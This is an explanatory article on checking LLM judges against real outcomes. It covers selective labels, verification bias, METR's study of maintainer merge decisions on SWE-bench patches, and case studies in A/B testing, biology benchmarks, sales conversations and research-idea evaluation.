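Companies usually use an LLM judge to block bad work, so nobody learns how the work it fails would have turned out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court wants to know whether a defendant would commit another crime if released, but can find out only for the people it releases. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans, admissions and healthcare as other examples.

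Suppose the competent judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 900 are good, and the operator uses only those that pass:

| | Turns out well | Turns out badly | Can the operator see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 810 | 20 | Yes |
| Failed | 90 | 80 | No |

The operator sees that 97.6% of the passed answers turned out well. But a judge that failed 17% of answers at random would have the same success rate among its passes if 97.6% of all the answers were good. Its 170 fails would be about 166 good answers and 4 bad ones. The two judges differ only in the outcomes of the answers they failed (the bottom row), which the operator can't see.

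The remedy is to use a random sample of the failed answers as well. If the operator uses 34 of the 170, about 18 will turn out well and 16 badly. Simply adding these to the other outcomes would still leave passed answers heavily overrepresented. Sensitivity would misleadingly appear to be 810/828, or 0.98, and specificity 16/36, or 0.44.

Medical researchers call this error verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Their correction uses the same weighting as an audit that samples passes and fails at different rates. Here, each sampled fail counts as five answers, which gives totals of 90 good answers and 80 bad ones. These totals recover the true sensitivity and specificity.

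Verification bias can reverse the conclusion of a study. Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of the 100 patients with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, but only 40 of the 400 with a normal scan do. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan appears to detect 91% of cancers and clear 58% of people without cancer. After correcting for the unequal biopsy rates, the figures are 57% and 91%.

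The correction assumes that chance alone decides which failed answers get through. If the operator picks the most promising ones, the sample will contain too many good answers. Standard methods for selection bias may not fix this. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these methods often can't repair selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. For example, if one kind of work never gets through, it has no outcomes to weight more heavily.

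Passed and failed work also need the same outcome check. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues) discusses a study of a quick test for elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result were supposed to get an X-ray, and those with a negative result a phone call 7–10 days later. But 181 patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway, which made a correction possible. Judged by X-rays alone, a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported and fell short of the desired 97%. A software company would risk the same error if it followed passed changes for months but had an engineer skim the failed ones.

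Some failed work is too dangerous to release. The operator may be able to try it in a copy of the system with no real users, or sample only tasks where mistakes do little harm. The results then apply only to those conditions.

### Why a 99% pass rate is hard to test

When a judge passes 99% of the work, there is little work it failed to sample from. Suppose it passes 990 of 1,000 answers, and 10 of those turn out to be bad. If the 10 answers it failed are all bad too, the judge caught half of the 20 bad answers, but if they are all good, it caught none of the 10 bad answers.

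A random fifth of the fails would be two answers. Even if the operator releases all ten and six turn out badly, the estimated specificity is 6/16, or 38%, and with so few fails anything from about 21% to 47% is plausible, even before allowing for chance among the passes. Collecting 100 fails would take 10,000 answers.

Cronin and Vickers show how unstable the correction becomes when it depends on a few cases. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans have cancer, but 87% if only one does. They also simulated screening 5,000 people and checking the true condition of a tenth of them, mostly those with high test results. The corrected results were about as precise as those from a study of 100 people in which everyone's condition was checked.

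If the judge gives scores, the operator can instead compare answers that barely passed with those that passed easily. Both groups get used, so no outcomes are missing. If the answers that barely passed do no worse, the scores are probably a poor measure of quality in that range.

### METR's study of merge decisions

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's test suite was the grader, and METR asked whether the software's maintainers would merge the patches that passed.

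Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, without being told who had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

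Maintainers can also disagree about good code, so METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24.2 points below the automated scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

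Some rejected patches had only style problems, but others didn't fix the issue or broke other code. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainers thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did under automated grading.

METR lists several limits:

- The merge decisions were hypothetical, and the maintainers didn't have their usual automated checks.
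- The issues were old, and maintainers may have recognised the human patches.
- The agents had one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.
- The study covers one benchmark and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Merge rates also rose more slowly than automated scores, by 9.6 points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models the analysis includes.

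The adjustment adds uncertainty that METR's intervals leave out. With only 47 human patches, the true human acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, so a model with a raw merge rate of 34% could have an adjusted rate of 43% to 63%. Because the adjustment divides by the human rate, it also assumes that maintainers are equally likely to reject a good patch from a person and from an AI.

The study also has a selective labels problem. Its main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. Correcting for this barely changed the results. But METR had not chosen the patches at random, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with tests rejecting valid work on up to 19% of issues. OpenAI's audit found many overly strict tests in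 the same benchmark, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

### Predicting the winners of A/B tests

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested whether a judge could predict which version of a web page had won a real A/B test. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions, but most of the results are unfavourable to them.

Gemini 3 Flash compared screenshots of the two versions in each of 330 tests, voting 16–20 times per test with the order varied. Its kappa with the recorded winners was 0.141 (interval 0.034 to 0.248), only slightly better than chance. Dooskin recalculated the statistics for 336 tests and found that 148 (44%) had not reached statistical significance, so many of the recorded winners were doubtful. On the 150 benchmark tests that had reached significance, kappa was 0.108 (−0.049 to 0.264), which is compatible with no skill.

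Judges agreed with each other far more than with the outcomes. Kappa was 0.74 between Gemini 3 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.88 between two prompts for Flash, but each judge's kappa with the real winners was only about 0.2. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing did no better when they predicted the results of 50 tests. Their average kappa was 0.53 with each other and −0.03 with the outcomes. A labelled set based on their opinions would have looked fairly reliable, but a judge that matched it perfectly would have predicted the outcomes no better than chance.

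Dooskin then looked at the judge's confident calls, where at least 80% of the votes went to one version. These covered 49% of the tests, and kappa on the statistically significant ones rose to 0.311 (0.025 to 0.555). The 80% cut-off gave the best result of the four tried, so some of the rise may be due to chance.

A follow-up on 109 tests that Dooskin had left out when developing the method counted only unanimous votes. There were 33:

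| | New version won | Original won |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picked the new version | 25 | 2 |
| Judge picked the original | 6 | 0 |

The judge was right 75.8% of the time, whereas always picking the new version would have been right 93.9%. The judge picked the original six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both tests that the original won. Kappa was −0.10 (−0.20 to 0).

This result is inconclusive. Dooskin had calculated in advance that confirming the judge's skill would take about 140 unanimous calls, and had decided that a smaller sample could neither confirm nor refute it. The original won only two of the tests, so they could hardly measure whether the judge recognises such wins. The result does show that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy, because an earlier run made the same call on all 31 tests that were unanimous in both runs.

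### Judging changes to a product

Product teams often use a judge to decide whether to release a new prompt or model. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) argues that agreement with human labels can't justify this use. The team needs to know whether changes that raise the judge's score also tend to improve the outcome. To find out, it needs data on similar past changes, with the judge's score and the outcome recorded for each.

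Such a comparison can make a good judge look bad, because both figures are noisy. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the scores account for. Noise reduces it as follows:

observed R² = reliability of the score changes × reliability of the outcome changes × true R²

Reliability here is the share of observed variation that is real rather than noise. In Schultzberg's example, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 reduce a true R² of 0.6 to an observed 0.24. The paper's remedy is to estimate the noise from each experiment's reported error and subtract it.

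A weak link between scores and outcomes isn't always due to noise. Schultzberg applied the method to 183 experiments from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for its stories, and the link was weak even though scores and outcomes were both measured precisely. Under the resulting decision rule, every change still needed an A/B test, so the scores could not replace any experiments.

When a team relies on a judge to screen changes, selective labels are an even bigger problem than with individual answers, because the team loses the outcomes of changes that pass as well as those that fail. A change that goes straight to all users has no comparison group, so nobody can measure its effect. If high scores stopped leading to improvements, the A/B tests on borderline changes might not reveal it. Schultzberg recommends A/B testing a random share of the clear passes and, if necessary,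 the clear fails.

A favourable A/B test doesn't always validate the judge. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service that used a judge to improve short explanations of its recommendations. In a five-week test on tens of millions of members, the explanations led to 0.3% more sessions in which people found something to watch. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the test shows that the explanations were useful but doesn't show whether those with higher scores were more useful than the rest.

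### Rubric scores and verified results in biology

Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, compared judges' scores with an objective check. In each of 24 tasks, AI agents received raw data on gene activity in tissue and had to reach a specific scientific conclusion. The researchers had first confirmed that the data supported each conclusion. A program checked the agents' final answers, and four language-model judges separately scored 792 attempts using rubrics that listed the important analysis steps.

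Only 47 attempts (5.9%) reached the right answer. Their average rubric score was 72%, compared with 46% for the others. If one correct and one incorrect attempt were chosen at random, the correct one would have the higher score about 79% of the time. The judges' scores were clearly related to correctness, but much less closely than their average correlation of 0.93 with each other might suggest.

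The mean rubric score had a correlation of 0.24 with whether that attempt passed, and 0.361 (0.074 to 0.573) with the replicate pass rate, the paper's term for the pass rate over repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. A rate over several attempts is less noisy than a single result, which could explain some of the difference. But the replicate pass rate probably includes partial credit, because it was above zero for 275 of 714 attempts. If only complete passes counted, the 47 passes, in groups of three attempts, could have put it above zero for at most 141. The 0.24 correlation is therefore the safer figure for complete success.

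The correlation with the replicate rate was almost as high within tasks (0.340), so the judges weren't just recognising easy tasks. The scores were most useful at the top. The highest-scoring tenth of attempts passed 34.2% of the time, almost six times the overall rate, though about two thirds of them were still wrong. In the middle of the range, higher scores didn't reliably mean more passes.

The scores would also be risky for comparing models. With the same agent software, GPT-5.4 had an average rubric score of about 63% and passed 4 of 72 attempts, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 46.5% and passed 8. There are too few passes to show which model is better, but they don't support the judges' much higher scores for GPT-5.4. Diks and colleagues recommend using the scores to diagnose partial progress, not to replace checking the answer.

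### Sales conversations

LLM judges have had some success at predicting sales. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 score 60 conversations between human sales staff and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. It rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Company records showed that 25 of the customers had paid, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.272 with payment.

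Two of the qualities correlated more strongly with the outcome than the combined score did. These were finding out what the customer needed (0.368) and pacing, or knowing when to move forward or pause (0.354). The correlation for remembering earlier parts of the conversation was only 0.018. Giving more weight to pacing and none to memory raised the combined score's correlation to 0.351. But the researchers chose these weights using the same 60 conversations, so the weights need testing on new ones.

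A judge may measure memory well, but its scores won't help predict sales if memory doesn't affect sales. An outcome test can therefore improve a rubric as well as check it.

A pilot with 14 conversations had suggested the opposite, that better scores went with fewer sales. But it mixed human staff with AI agents, and the human conversations came from completed sales while none of the AI ones led to a sale. The apparent effect mostly reflected this difference. Outcome tests should therefore compare passes and fails separately for each kind of worker.

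Sales were also far more common in the 60 conversations than in the service overall, where only about 0.5% of conversations led to one. In ordinary use, even most high-scoring conversations would therefore end without a sale.

### Research ideas

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested a judge on 200 AI-generated research ideas. The system that produced them could use only papers from before June 2023. Jiang then looked for similar papers from the next 30 months. An idea scored highly if it resembled a paper that had many citations or appeared at a leading conference.

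Half of the ideas came from a version of the system that could search earlier papers. Their average score for later impact was 2.5 times that of the other half, but the judge rated the two halves almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas from the version with search, those the judge considered more novel tended to score lower on later impact (correlation −0.29).

Jiang's measure gives an idea zero if no similar paper appeared, even though it may be a good idea that nobody tried. Selective labels therefore affect this result too. Original ideas are especially likely to have no match, so the negative correlation with novelty may come partly from the measure rather than the judge.

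Assigning ideas at random avoids this problem. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an experiment by Si and colleagues in which 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. AI had produced 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. Beforehand, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas were rated 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reviewers were people, so the experiment doesn't test language-model judges, but it shows how much ratings can change once every idea has been carried out.

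A judge can also learn directly from outcomes. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas whose benchmark results were already known. They removed the results from the descriptions and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick the idea that had performed better. On ideas held out of training, it chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

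The pairs came from public leaderboards, which rarely include ideas that failed so badly that nobody published them. The trained model can therefore help rank plausible ideas, but its accuracy at rejecting hopeless ones is unknown.
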